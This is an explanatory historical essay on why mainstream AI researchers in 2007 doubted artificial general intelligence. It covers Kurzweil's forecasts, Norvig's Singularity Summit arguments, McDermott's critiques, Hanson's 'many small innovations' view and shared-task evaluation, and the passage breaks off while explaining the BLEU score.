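# Why mainstream AI researchers doubted artificial general intelligence in 2007

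## What "artificial general intelligence" meant in 2007 and who doubted it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system able to learn and perform the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can. In 2007 nobody had built one, and few artificial intelligence (AI) researchers were trying to. Most wrote software for single, well-defined tasks such as translating text, playing chess or ranking web pages, and many regarded the general aim as distant, vague or a poor use of a research career. A small group that had begun to organise under the name AGI thought they were mistaken, as did some of the field's most senior figures. The two sides disagreed partly about what machines would be able to do and partly about what researchers should work on, two questions that are easy to confuse.

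### From Dartmouth to specialised problems

The aim of general machine intelligence is as old as the field's name. In August 1955 four researchers requested funding for a two-month, ten-man study of "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following summer. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a well-chosen group to make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and small to match the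 higher functions of the brain, but they thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs.

Early AI programs proved theorems and solved puzzles, which raised expectations. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The General Problem Solver, one of the best-known programs, shows why the prediction failed. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the first book on AGI, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel explain that the program broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until a simple rule of thumb could deal with each. It solved some neat puzzles this way, but it learned nothing from them, and its rigid method limited what else it could do. Programs that searched through possible plans also had too many to check.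 With thirty options at each step, there are 900 two-step plans and about 590 trillion ten-step plans.

In 1966 an official US committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and federal funding for it all but ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that AI methods failed outside toy problems because the number of possibilities exploded, and most British support for the field ended. Researchers call such a collapse of money and interest an AI winter. Another came in the late 1980s. Companies had bought "expert systems", programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. The rules were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their writers had not foreseen. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national effort of the 1980s to build reasoning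 computers, also ended without the machines its planners had promised. Pennachin and Goertzel thought the project failed because it lacked a theory of how a mind works, and that many researchers wrongly concluded from it that trying to build a whole mind is a bad idea.

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the outline of a talk he gave in Shanghai in June 2007, Pei Wang (2007) dates the field's turn to special-purpose work to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it partly to the difficulty of the original problem. The field also specialised because it was growing, as sciences ordinarily do. Rodney Brooks (2018), who directed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science and AI laboratory until 2007, recalls in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* that researchers went deeper into the subproblems they had found until nobody could keep up with the whole field. Groups then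 broke away and set up their own journals and conferences, where the reviewers knew the history of the problem. Brooks counts at least twenty or thirty such groups, including computer vision, which grew to thousands of researchers.

### What AI could do in 2007

By 2007 the specialised approach had produced systems that millions of people used. Machine translation, the scene of one of the first disappointments, was among them. Older systems relied on dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand. Statistical systems learned from large collections of sentences that people had already translated. To translate a French sentence *f*, such a system in its textbook form looked for the English sentence *e* that gave the highest value of

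P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*).

The system estimated P(*e*), how likely *e* is as a piece of English, by counting short runs of words in English text. It estimated P(*f* | *e*), how likely a translator would be to produce *f* from *e*, by counting which words and phrases had matched in the translated pairs. In 2007 Google switched its public translation service to its own statistical system. Readers could often get the gist of a foreign news report from its translations, though the system used no model of the events in the report.

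Driverless vehicles had improved even faster. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered prizes for them from 2004. That year the best entry got a little over seven miles into a desert course of about 140 miles. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In November 2007 DARPA moved the race to the streets of a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Six finished. The organisers gave the teams a digital map of the roads beforehand and kept pedestrians off the course.

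Web search, the most profitable of these technologies, matched the words of a query against an index and ranked the results, partly by the links between pages. A link counted for more if it came from a page that many others linked to. The search engine returned a list of pages for the user to read.

The abilities AI systems lacked in 2007 were mostly ones that children have. That year, researchers at Microsoft built Asirra, a security check that kept programs out of websites by asking visitors to pick out the cats from a dozen photographs of cats and dogs. They thought this task was hard for software. No program could read a short story and reliably answer ordinary questions about it, or hold an open conversation for long without revealing that it was a program. Skill in one task also did not carry over to others. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov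 in 1997, could not have played draughts without being reprogrammed.

### The terms

Everything described in the last few paragraphs is narrow AI, meaning software built for one defined task. Pennachin and Goertzel used the term for the vast majority of the field. They contrasted it with programs that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and that control themselves, with their "own thoughts, worries, feelings". An inner life is a much stronger requirement than breadth, and most of the arguments of 2007 don't depend on a program having one.

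Peter Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, defined general intelligence as the domain-independent skills that let a system acquire knowledge in many domains, or "the ability to learn anything". Wang and Goertzel (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the proceedings of the first AGI workshop, meant a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the proper experience. As Wang quotes the chapter, they did not mean a system that can already solve every kind of problem in every domain. In this sense, a new employee who has never seen a tax form has general intelligence, while a tax program that has processed a million of them does not. Even people are not fully general. Pennachin and Goertzel point out that most of us estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation.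 Critics who thought "general intelligence" a confused idea could use that concession to support their case.

"Human-level AI" means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In 2007 writers often used the term for the same goal as AGI, although it refers to how well a system performs, while AGI refers to how broad its abilities are. A machine that could learn anything, but only slowly and clumsily, would be general without being at human level.

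"Strong AI" was a more confusing term because it had two meanings. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what others called AGI. Philosophers used it for a thesis, named and attacked by John Searle in 1980, that a computer running the right program would really have a mind rather than just behave as if it had one. Someone can expect machines to do all human work and still reject strong AI in Searle's sense.

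The use of "AGI" has since shifted again. In 2007 the term did not refer to any particular technology, but Wang complains that many people now equate it with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026, also describes a technical term whose meaning has slipped.

### The group that took the name

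Around 2002, Goertzel, a mathematician who ran a small AI company, was editing a collection with Pennachin on broadly capable AI, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel wrote in a 2011 note, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that he knew this title was too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997. Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence" to "strong AI" partly because of Searle's thesis and partly because the opposite, "weak", seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built Deep Blue. "General" also recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

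Pennachin and Goertzel held that general intelligence had been AI research's original subject and that its difficulty had driven most researchers away. They complained that AGI had got a bad reputation, as though it were a perpetual motion machine. They rejected the comparison because well-established physical laws strongly imply that perpetual motion machines are impossible, while no known science rules out AGI.

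*Artificial General Intelligence* came out on 30 November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, though most of its chapters dated from 2002 and 2003. In the publisher's description, Goertzel and Pennachin distinguished AGI research by its focus on engineering general intelligence "in the short term". "AGI" could therefore mean a kind of machine or a programme to build that machine soon, and a researcher could dismiss the programme without taking a position on the machine.

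About 40 researchers attended the group's first workshop, in Washington on 20 and 21 May 2006, the same year that senior AI researchers met at Dartmouth to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary. The group's yearly conference began in 2008 and its journal in 2009, but both stayed small. Brooks, a critic of the movement, counted about 20 papers at each conference and 47 in the journal's first ten years, and saw little common ground among the people who used the name AGI. The founders also claimed only modest results. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that none of the approaches in their book had yet been "terribly successful" as AGI, and that some were still in the design phase.

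### Kurzweil's forecast

The wider public and many researchers associated human-level AI with a predicted date. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. He estimated that about 10¹⁶ calculations a second would be enough to reproduce what the brain does. Extrapolating from the exponential fall in the price of computing, he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing power by around 2020. He also argued that brain scanning was improving at a similar pace, so that by the late 2020s scientists would understand the brain's methods well enough to copy them in software. He predicted that the Singularity, a period of very rapid change brought about by machines more intelligent than people, would come in 2045.

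Kurzweil's prediction combined several forecasts, and a reader could reject any one of them without rejecting the rest. Goertzel, for example, did not accept that copying the brain was the only plausible route. His *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), published that December in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, was partly a reply to a critique of Kurzweil by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Goertzel found McDermott's case against the Singularity unconvincing, but he suggested that programs quite unlike people might reach human level first by acting in virtual worlds. Many mainstream researchers, by contrast, approached the subject as opponents of Kurzweil's dates. When a scientist of the period dismissed "the Singularity", it often takes some reading to see whether they were rejecting the date, the method or the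 whole idea of a thinking machine.

### The mainstream, and four things a sceptic could mean

The mainstream, or establishment, means the researchers who led the large AI conferences, university departments, journals and corporate laboratories. They had no official position on AGI, and they overlapped with the AGI community. Wang's June 2007 talk listed thirteen active AGI projects, including Soar and ACT-R, two long-running models of human thinking from American universities, and Cog, a humanoid robot from Brooks's laboratory. Goertzel's defence of the Singularity appeared in one of the establishment's main journals.

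People inside and outside this group expressed doubts about AGI, and the doubts come down to four different claims:

- AGI is impossible: no computer program could have general intelligence, however much time and money its builders had.
- AGI is far off: people could build it, but not for many decades, or for centuries.
- AGI is badly defined: nobody has said clearly enough what would count as success.
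- AGI is not worth working on now: researchers would do more good with their time on something else.

People can fairly be called sceptics about AGI for different reasons, and some of them would still fund research on it. Suppose a foundation asks four advisers about a ten-year project to build a machine that can learn any office job. Anna believes no program will ever manage it, but she finds the goal clear and would fund the attempt because psychologists will learn something about thought from how it fails. Bruno thinks success is possible and easy to recognise but a hundred years away, and he wants to start now because the work will take so long. Chloe can't tell whether the goal is possible or near, because "any office job" could mean almost anything, but she would fund the project in the hope that it produces a better definition. David expects that a determined team could succeed in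 fifteen years and knows how he would test the result, but he votes no because the same money would give hospitals a program for reading X-rays in three years.

Real doubters usually held more than one of these claims, but some held one without another. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom LessWrong's *AGI skepticism* quotes, thought that AGI "might happen someday" but doubted that it would in the next couple of centuries, an even longer estimate than Bruno's. Wang and Goertzel's chapter for the 2006 workshop answered eight common objections, and most of them fit the same scheme. "AGI is impossible" is Anna's view. "There is no such thing as general intelligence" is similar to Chloe's but stronger. The objections that special-purpose systems work better and that AGI research bears no fruit support David's. "It is too early to work on AGI" combines a judgment about distance with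 one about priorities, and Bruno's position shows that the second does not follow from the first. The objection that AGI is dangerous is an odd one to include, since it has force only for someone who thinks that AGI might work.

Each claim would also take different evidence to refute. A working system would refute Anna, and the date it arrived would show how wrong Bruno had been. A test that most researchers accept would refute Chloe, whether or not any machine had passed it. David is the hardest to prove wrong, because even if AGI arrived within his fifteen years, the money could still have done more good in the hospitals in 2007.

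## The case that human-level AI was not near

Anyone who thought AGI was possible but far off had to explain why it would take so long. Saying that nobody knew how to build one wasn't enough, because that is true of every machine until somebody builds it. The better arguments drew on how technology in general, and AI research in particular, had progressed over the previous decades. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the field's leading textbook, made several of them on 9 September 2007, when he opened the second day of the Singularity Summit in San Francisco.

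### Norvig at the Singularity Summit

The audience was an unlikely one for a cautious forecast. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that wanted future superhuman AI to be friendly to people, convened the meeting, and about 600 people came. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reports that Kurzweil told them by video link to expect AI before 2030. Voss thought it would almost certainly take less than ten years and quite likely less than five. Goertzel called his talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". He had met Norvig at Google that June, and in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007) he explained why he doubted the rumour that the company was building an AGI in-house.

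Norvig began with the size of the predictions. According to an attendee's blog post, *Google and Continuous Improvement*, he was used to forecasting gains of 1 or 2 per cent, whereas people who predict AGI expect a gain of 100 per cent or more. Small gains compound, so thirty-five successive improvements of 2 per cent also double a system's performance (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2). But a team that has made those improvements can estimate the time to the next doubling from how long they took, while someone who forecasts the big jump directly has no such record.

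Norvig also looked for signs that a sudden advance was coming. He searched Google Scholar, an index of academic papers, for "AI" together with "unlike previous", a phrase authors use to present their method as new. The results went back to 1968, and he could not tell the early claims of a breakthrough from the recent ones. He concluded that the field was not on the verge of a major discovery.

The search is good evidence that announcements of new approaches in 2007 were no reason to expect AGI soon, because researchers had been announcing departures from all earlier work since 1968. It is much weaker evidence that no breakthrough was coming. Journals favor new work, so researchers will call their work new whether their field is about to advance quickly or has stalled. An important method can also look ordinary when it first appears. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a way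 of training neural networks with many layers, which helped start the revival that later transformed AI. Someone skimming that year's abstracts could easily have taken it for just another improvement.

One of Norvig's examples in Bailey's report was of a forecaster who expected too little. Arthur C. Clarke's 1986 novel *The Songs of Distant Earth* is set some 1,500 years in the future, but its characters can save only a few billion pages of humanity's books, and one user at a time can search them, waiting tens of seconds for an answer. Twenty years after the novel came out, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of users in tenths of a second. Clarke was no pessimist about technology, yet he was wrong by well over a thousand years. A listener could fairly have asked whether forecasts of a distant AGI were too pessimistic in the same way.

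Much of the talk concerned how AGI would arrive rather than when. Norvig invented parallel subjects such as "Artificial General Space Exploration" and "Artificial General Materials Science". He expected continuous innovation to produce more advanced abilities in such fields, without any "big bang". The Singularity, he said, is "a period, not a point", and people would see how much had changed only when they looked back. Brooks gave his own talk at the meeting almost the same title, according to *Singularity Summit*, a list of talks kept by the organisers, who were later renamed MIRI. Norvig repeated the view in a later interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Peter Norvig Discusses*, where he compares AGI with the change from driving to a library to carrying the world's information in a pocket. He says people would have called that change a singularity if it had happened in a day,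 but it took years and they got used to it.

However, AGI could arrive gradually and still arrive soon. It could come piece by piece between 2010 and 2020, or all at once in 2150. Neither Bailey nor the blog post reports a date from Norvig. Singularity enthusiasts expect a jump because a general AI could do AI research, and Norvig's parallels leave this out, since a better alloy cannot do materials science.

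### Steady growth and special dates

Norvig's best-known argument used economic growth to challenge Kurzweil's claim that progress is accelerating. Farber (2007), in *Google co-evolving with the Web*, reports him saying that US output had grown exponentially at a constant rate, with no great acceleration that anyone could attribute to technology, and that much the same was true of the world. Bailey gives the world economy's growth rate as 1.6 per cent a year over the past century and adds that Norvig made the same point about life expectancy. That figure fits output per person better than total output, which grew at closer to 3 per cent a year over the twentieth century, but the argument works at either rate.

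Suppose output starts at *Y*₀ and grows by 3 per cent a year. After *t* years it is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ × 1.03ᵗ.

Output that grows at 3 per cent a year doubles about every 23 years (ln 2 / ln 1.03), whatever the starting date. An economy that produces 100 units in 1900 produces 200 around 1923, 400 around 1947, 800 around 1970 and 1,600 around 1994. An economist who draws the curve in 1947 sees that output rose by 200 in the last 23 years and by only 100 in the 23 years before, and she may think growth is just taking off. Her successor in 1994 sees gains of 800 and 400 over the same intervals, and puts the take-off in 1994. Any two stretches of an exponential curve that cover the same number of years have the same shape at different scales, so the curve seems to bend upward wherever the observer is. At 1.6 per cent a year, output takes about 44 years to double, and the illusion is the same.

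Exponential growth alone gives no reason to think that 2007, 2029 or 2045 is special, so no argument can rely on how steep the curve looks.

Steady progress can still produce a significant date, when it passes the human level. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the idea of the Singularity, described a version of it that required no acceleration in the trend. In his slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he assumed only that computing would keep improving exponentially for a few more decades, and he expected the result to be creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day people. Chess programs, for example, had improved fairly steadily for decades, and 1997 stands out in that trend only because it was when they reached Kasparov's level.

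Economic output also reflects the technology that people already use. A laboratory ten years from AGI and one a hundred years from it would both have contributed almost nothing to GDP in 2007. Steady growth is therefore evidence against the claim that technology was already speeding up the whole economy, but hardly any evidence against a forecast for 2029. A century is also a short record. Before industrialisation the world economy grew by perhaps 0.1 per cent a year, a rate at which output doubles in about 700 years. Someone with good statistics in 1700 could have made Norvig's argument and failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

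Kurzweil answered, Bailey reports, that his projections mostly concern information technology and that GDP figures leave out how much better products have become. An Apple II computer with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money. A new low-end iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. The inflation-adjusted price had fallen by 85 per cent, and the iMac had about twenty thousand times as much memory. Kurzweil had a point, but the example overstates it, because US government statisticians had been adjusting computer prices for quality since the 1980s. The official figures therefore already included some of the gain he thought was missing.

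Stronger evidence of exponential progress within AI came from Brooks, who was not enthusiastic about Kurzweil's Singularity. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) reports that he compared two robot vehicles from Stanford, one that covered 2 metres in six hours in 1979 and one that covered 200 kilometres in the same time in 2005. The 2-metre figure is probably missing a zero, because the Stanford Cart of 1979 completed courses of about 20 metres in roughly five hours. Going from 20 metres to 200 kilometres is a ten-thousandfold gain in 26 years. That is a doubling about every two years, while the economy took more than ten times as long to double.

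This progress was limited to driving, however. Like the Cart, the car of 2005 could not answer questions about a short story. Judging whether AGI was near required a measure of how well systems transferred skills from one task to another, which neither GDP nor distance driven provided.

### The missing components

Norvig came closest to an argument about AI itself when he listed what an AGI would need. Farber and the attendee's post give the same six items:

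- probabilistic first-order logic, which is a way of reasoning about things and their relations when the facts are uncertain;
- hierarchical representation and problem solving, for example going from pixels to lines, from lines to faces, and from faces to people in a crowd;
- learning over both of these, so that the system gets its rules and its levels from experience;
- lots of data to learn from;
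- online operation, meaning that the system keeps updating what it has learned as new data come in;
- efficiency, without which the rest would take too long to be useful.

Probabilistic first-order logic shows how demanding the list was. Ordinary first-order logic can express "all friends of smokers smoke", a rule that covers any number of people, but a single friend who doesn't smoke makes the rule false. Probability theory can handle exceptions, but its standard tools worked on a fixed list of variables and had no natural way to state a rule about everybody. By 2007 researchers had begun to combine the two. In one method, called Markov logic, each rule *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, and the probability of a possible state of the world *x* is

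P(*x*) = (1/*Z*) exp(Σᵢ *wᵢ* *nᵢ*(*x*)).

Here *nᵢ*(*x*) is the number of cases in which rule *i* holds, and *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each exception to a rule makes a state of the world less likely, whereas in ordinary logic it would make that state impossible.

The difficulty is the amount of calculation required, even for a village of 100 people with one rule about smoking. Each person may or may not count each of the other 99 as a friend. That makes 9,900 yes-or-no facts, so friendship alone gives 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ possible states of the world, and *Z* is a sum over all of them. No computer could do that sum directly, so researchers relied on approximations. They also wanted programs to learn the rules as well as the weights, which is harder still.

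In 2007, different groups had working versions of most of the six components. Google's translation system learned from a great deal of data, and Google's search engine updated its index continually and answered quickly. But nobody had a single system with all six, and the argument gets its force from the need for all of them at once. If, for illustration, each component has an 80 per cent chance of being ready by 2030 and the chances are independent, the chance that all six are ready is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, so someone could think every step likely and still think AGI by 2030 unlikely.

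An optimist could challenge this calculation. The six items were probably not independent, since a good enough learning method might build its own hierarchy from the data, and several items would then arrive together. If the six came down to two, the chance in the illustration would rise to 64 per cent. Norvig may also have included something an AGI can do without, since later language models acquired broad abilities without an explicit probabilistic logic. The list also suggests that he thought AGI was possible. Researchers presented papers on all six subjects at the main AI conferences, and the attendee understood Norvig to mean that an algorithm given lots of data might eventually succeed.

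### McDermott, Kurzweil and Goertzel

In July 2006, Kurzweil argued to fellows of AAAI, the main American society for AI research, that they could be confident a machine would pass the Turing test within 25 years. A machine passes this test if people who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a human. In their notes on the talk, in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*, Chao and Aggarwal (2006) report that he conceded children still outdid machines. They also record Marvin Minsky's remark that nobody could yet tell a machine how to tie shoelaces. Kurzweil argued that timing is the key to invention, and that inventors should study mathematical models of technology trends to get it right.

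McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, replied to Kurzweil's book in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), a seven-page paper in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Goertzel's answer appeared in the same journal in December 2007. Proulx (2007), in a summary of Goertzel's article, lists three criticisms from McDermott that Goertzel tried to answer.

One objection was that Kurzweil had not proved that a Singularity is coming. His charts projected what a calculation would cost in 2020 or 2030, but they did not show how cheaper calculation would lead to intelligence. Goertzel did not claim to have a proof either. He thought the long-term future of AGI was too uncertain for that kind of prediction and recommended scenario analysis, in which researchers, technology pundits and business leaders work out a range of specific futures. His own scenarios included steady incremental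 progress, dead ends and several versions of a Singularity. He also wished that Kurzweil had put confidence intervals around his dates, because people are usually overconfident.

McDermott was right on this point, and Goertzel more or less granted it. Everything in Norvig's talk was consistent with the scenario of steady incremental progress. Goertzel went on to defend a more modest claim, that the Singularity is a serious hypothesis and people might create AGI within our lifetimes. McDermott's objection removes one reason to believe the 2029 date, but it doesn't refute this more modest claim or offer another date.

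McDermott's stronger objection to Kurzweil's timetable was that scientists could scan a brain into a computer and still not understand human intelligence. By 1986 researchers had mapped the connections among the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but two decades later nobody could predict the worm's behaviour from the map. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons. At the Summit, Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, wondered whether theories based only on neurons and synapses left out other important parts of the brain, such as glial cells. If so, nobody yet knew what a scanner would have to capture.

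The natural reply comes from Goertzel's reconstruction of Kurzweil's route, in which scientists would scan brains, build emulations (working copies in software) and study those before designing an AGI that could improve itself. An emulation ought to be far easier to study than a living brain, because researchers could pause it, record every cell, remove a part and run it again.

That would help a great deal once an emulation worked, but it wouldn't help anyone build one, and by then human-level AI would already exist, whether or not anyone understood it. The builders would have to know which details of a brain to copy. Kurzweil expected that knowledge to arrive by the late 2020s because scanners were improving so quickly, but he had no similar trend for understanding the brain. Computing power was not the obstacle. Bailey mentions a company, Artificial Development, that was working on a simulated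 cortex of 20 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human one, but someone with enough simulated neurons would still need to know what they should compute. McDermott had the stronger argument about timing in this exchange.

McDermott also thought it unrealistic of Kurzweil to expect machines to keep increasing their own abilities without limit, but this argument was weaker. Whether ability keeps growing or levels off depends on how much each round of improvement adds. If a program starts with an ability of 1 and adds 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, with each gain half the previous one, its ability approaches 2 but never passes it. If each round instead multiplies its ability by 1.5, ten rounds take it to about 58. In 2007 nobody had measurements that could settle which case was more like a program redesigning itself.

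There is presumably some limit even in the second case, but it weakens Kurzweil's argument only if it is close to the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, told the Summit that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. Such a machine would change the world even if it never became cleverer than a person and its speed were limited. So Goertzel had good reason to find McDermott's arguments against self-improving AI inadequate. But the dispute has little bearing on when human-level AI would arrive, because it is mostly about what happens after somebody has built a machine that can do AI research.

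As an alternative to brain-based approaches, Goertzel wanted to connect learning programs to characters in Second Life, an online world that people visited through animated figures. Talking parrots, each with its own knowledge and habits, would learn language from thousands of human visitors, and virtual babies might do the same. The visitors would provide plenty of data on a continuing basis, which covers two items on Norvig's list. But Goertzel still needed a program that could learn from these interactions, and in 2007 nobody had solved that problem for the other routes either.

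### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, described in 2008 what he took to be the standard view among the field's veterans. They thought human-level AI would mostly require a great many small innovations, and that they knew roughly how many were still needed and how fast researchers could produce them. People who looked for one big idea mostly rediscovered old ideas, which added little compared with the small innovations. This would explain why Norvig's search turned up the same claims of novelty decade after decade. Brooks had told Hanson that he and Norvig had tried, politely and without much success, to explain the veterans' view at a Singularity Summit.

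The AI researcher Roger Schank told reporters in the 1970s and 1980s that machines as smart as people would come within his lifetime. By 2008 he no longer expected them even in his grandson's lifetime. He had watched the field for decades and thought it had barely moved closer to the goal.

The argument divides the amount of work remaining by the rate of progress, but Hanson gave no figures for either. Suppose human-level AI needs 10,000 more innovations and researchers make 100 a year, which would put it a century away. If each of those guesses could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the answer could be anything from 11 to 900 years. The rate could also change. If researchers make 5 per cent more innovations each year than the year before, they reach 10,000 in about 37 years. Veterans may well have had a good sense of the pace of their own subfields, but to estimate a date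 they also needed to know how much work remained, and nobody had ever finished such a project and counted the innovations it took.

The switch to statistical machine translation raises a more basic doubt, because one change of method replaced a great many of the linguists' handwritten rules, each a small innovation of the kind the veterans had in mind. The veterans were not simply wrong, since the new systems also needed many small improvements. But a better learning method can suddenly reduce the number of innovations still needed, and researchers cannot foresee this from experience with the old method.

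Some believers in the Singularity agreed with the veterans that ideas were scarcer than computing power. In his talk at the Summit, Yudkowsky cited a claim by Geordie Rose, of the computer company D-Wave, that a 2007 algorithm on 1977 hardware would beat a 1977 algorithm on 2007 hardware. Yudkowsky thought a billion operations a second, one ten-millionth of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, might be enough to start an intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself smarter. But he added that writing such an efficient program would take another hundred years' worth of science. A less efficient program might work on faster computers, so he was not predicting that AGI was a hundred years away.

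In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky stressed that an AI might alter its own architecture more finely and easily than people can alter theirs. Hanson answered that people already reorganise their institutions and train themselves in new ways of thinking, and he thought it unlikely that a single computer would transform itself within months. If progress is the sum of thousands of small ideas from thousands of people, one machine will struggle to outpace them all, at least until it can do the work of a large part of the field.

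Hanson agreed with the veterans about AI that people program, but he set aside AI copied from a human brain. A copy would already contain evolution's innovations, so nobody would have to reinvent them one at a time. A sceptic about copying had to argue instead that nobody yet knew which details of a brain to copy.

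## The case that general intelligence was the wrong research target

McDermott (2007) argued in *Level-headed* that a researcher working on "human-level AI" has no obvious first task and no easy way to tell, at the end of a year, whether she is any closer. Unlike most arguments about timing, this objection would have held even if somebody had shown in 2007 that human-level AI was ten years away. The paper appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, where McDermott had criticised Kurzweil the year before.

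### "Human-level" as a goal

McDermott did not think that human-level AI was a well-defined goal. The word "level" suggests a single scale, and abilities don't lie on one. A program might do arithmetic ten times as well as a person and understand stories a tenth as well. The average of the two ratios is 5.05, which puts the program far above human level. Their geometric mean (the square root of 10 × 0.1) is exactly 1, which puts it at human level. If the program is rated by its weakest ability, it scores 0.1, far below human level.

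Researchers could do without a definition if they agreed on milestones, but McDermott next argued that the milestones keep changing. For decades people treated championship chess as a mark of high intelligence, but few still did after Deep Blue won. Allen (1998), in *AI Growing Up*, suggested that people who think a chess machine must be superintelligent feel threatened and play down the achievement. He expected the same people to calmly accept a machine that understood language, though that is much harder to build. He added that researchers could misjudge difficulty just as badly.

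A more charitable explanation for why the mileposts move is that researchers learn what the tasks require. In 1960 a sensible person could believe that a chess champion needed broad understanding. Deep Blue showed that a machine could win by examining some 200 million positions a second, so dropping chess from the list was a correction. But a researcher who chose chess in 1960 as a step toward general intelligence would still have reached her milepost without getting noticeably closer to her goal.

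McDermott thought language was the obstacle people neglected when they discussed human-level AI. Raymond Mooney, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, saw a similar gap in language research. Foresight Institute's *NLP state of the art* quotes his observation that statistical learning had become the dominant approach to translation and grammatical analysis, but that there was "precious little research" on learning for deeper semantic analysis, which means working out what a sentence says in enough detail to reason from it.

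A children's story shows the difficulty. Jane is invited to Jack's birthday party and wonders if he will like a kite. She shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. A child understands that Jane wants to buy Jack the kite and can't afford it, though the story never mentions buying anything. Eugene Charniak analysed such stories in the early 1970s. The notes by Chao and Aggarwal record a complaint in 2006 that a program that had dealt with one such story would have to start from scratch with the next.

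McDermott still expected researchers to solve language eventually, given new ideas, so he did not think human-level AI was impossible, only that it was badly defined and lacked a crucial component. His emphasis on language gave researchers a more definite goal, but perhaps only slightly more definite. A program that could understand any story would have to know about birthdays, money, friendship and whatever else people write about, and so it might well have the general intelligence that McDermott thought too vague to aim at.

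### Can a vague goal guide research?

The history of AI suggests that a vague goal can guide research. The participants in the 1956 Dartmouth project arrived at different times, mostly kept to their own work and agreed on no general theory, but their shared idea that computers could perform intelligent tasks was enough to start a field. Medicine has also managed for a long time without an exact definition of health. A vague goal can at least help researchers choose between methods. Someone who wants general intelligence has a reason to prefer a program that learns both chess and draughts to one that plays slightly better chess.

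Others tried to make the goal less vague. Wang, in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the field should study general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment and can work with insufficient knowledge and resources. This definition doesn't mention people, so nobody has to decide what counts as human-level intelligence. It excludes programs that work only when their designer has specified the whole problem in advance. In 2005, Nils Nilsson of Stanford had proposed measuring the goal by the share of people's ordinary paid jobs that machines could do acceptably. Matthew Ginsberg's 1993 textbook defined AI as the effort to build a system that reliably passes the Turing test.

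These proposals address the complaint that nobody could define success, but they are less useful for deciding what to do next. If judges identify one program as a machine after ten seconds and a better one after a minute, both have failed the Turing test. Nilsson's measure allows for partial success, but a laboratory could improve its learning program for years before the program could hold one more job. Researchers needed a measure that would show progress after a few months' work, and specialised tasks gave them one.

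### Research by shared task and score

Much of the mainstream organised its work around shared tasks, in which an organiser sets one problem for every team, specifies the data they may use, and scores their systems on examples none of them has seen. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ran a well-known shared task in machine translation. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *NIST 2005 Open Machine Translation (OpenMT) Evaluation*, the series began in 2001 as part of a DARPA programme, and its designers wanted the tests to be simple and to focus on the core technology.

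In the 2005 round, NIST (2005) gave entrants 100 news articles in Arabic and 100 in Chinese to translate into English. Twenty sites took part, including universities, companies and the US Army's research laboratory. The articles dated from December 2004 and January 2005, and teams could train their systems only on material that existed before December. Each team ran its own software and submitted the output. A program calculated a score called BLEU by comparing the output with four human translations of each article.

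BLEU measures how many runs of words a translation shares with the human versions. In its standard form it is

*b* × ⁴√(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄).

Here *p*₁ is the proportion of single words in the output that also occur in a human translation, *p*₂ is the same proportion for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to runs of four. The factor *b* lowers the score if the output is too short. A perfect match scores 1.

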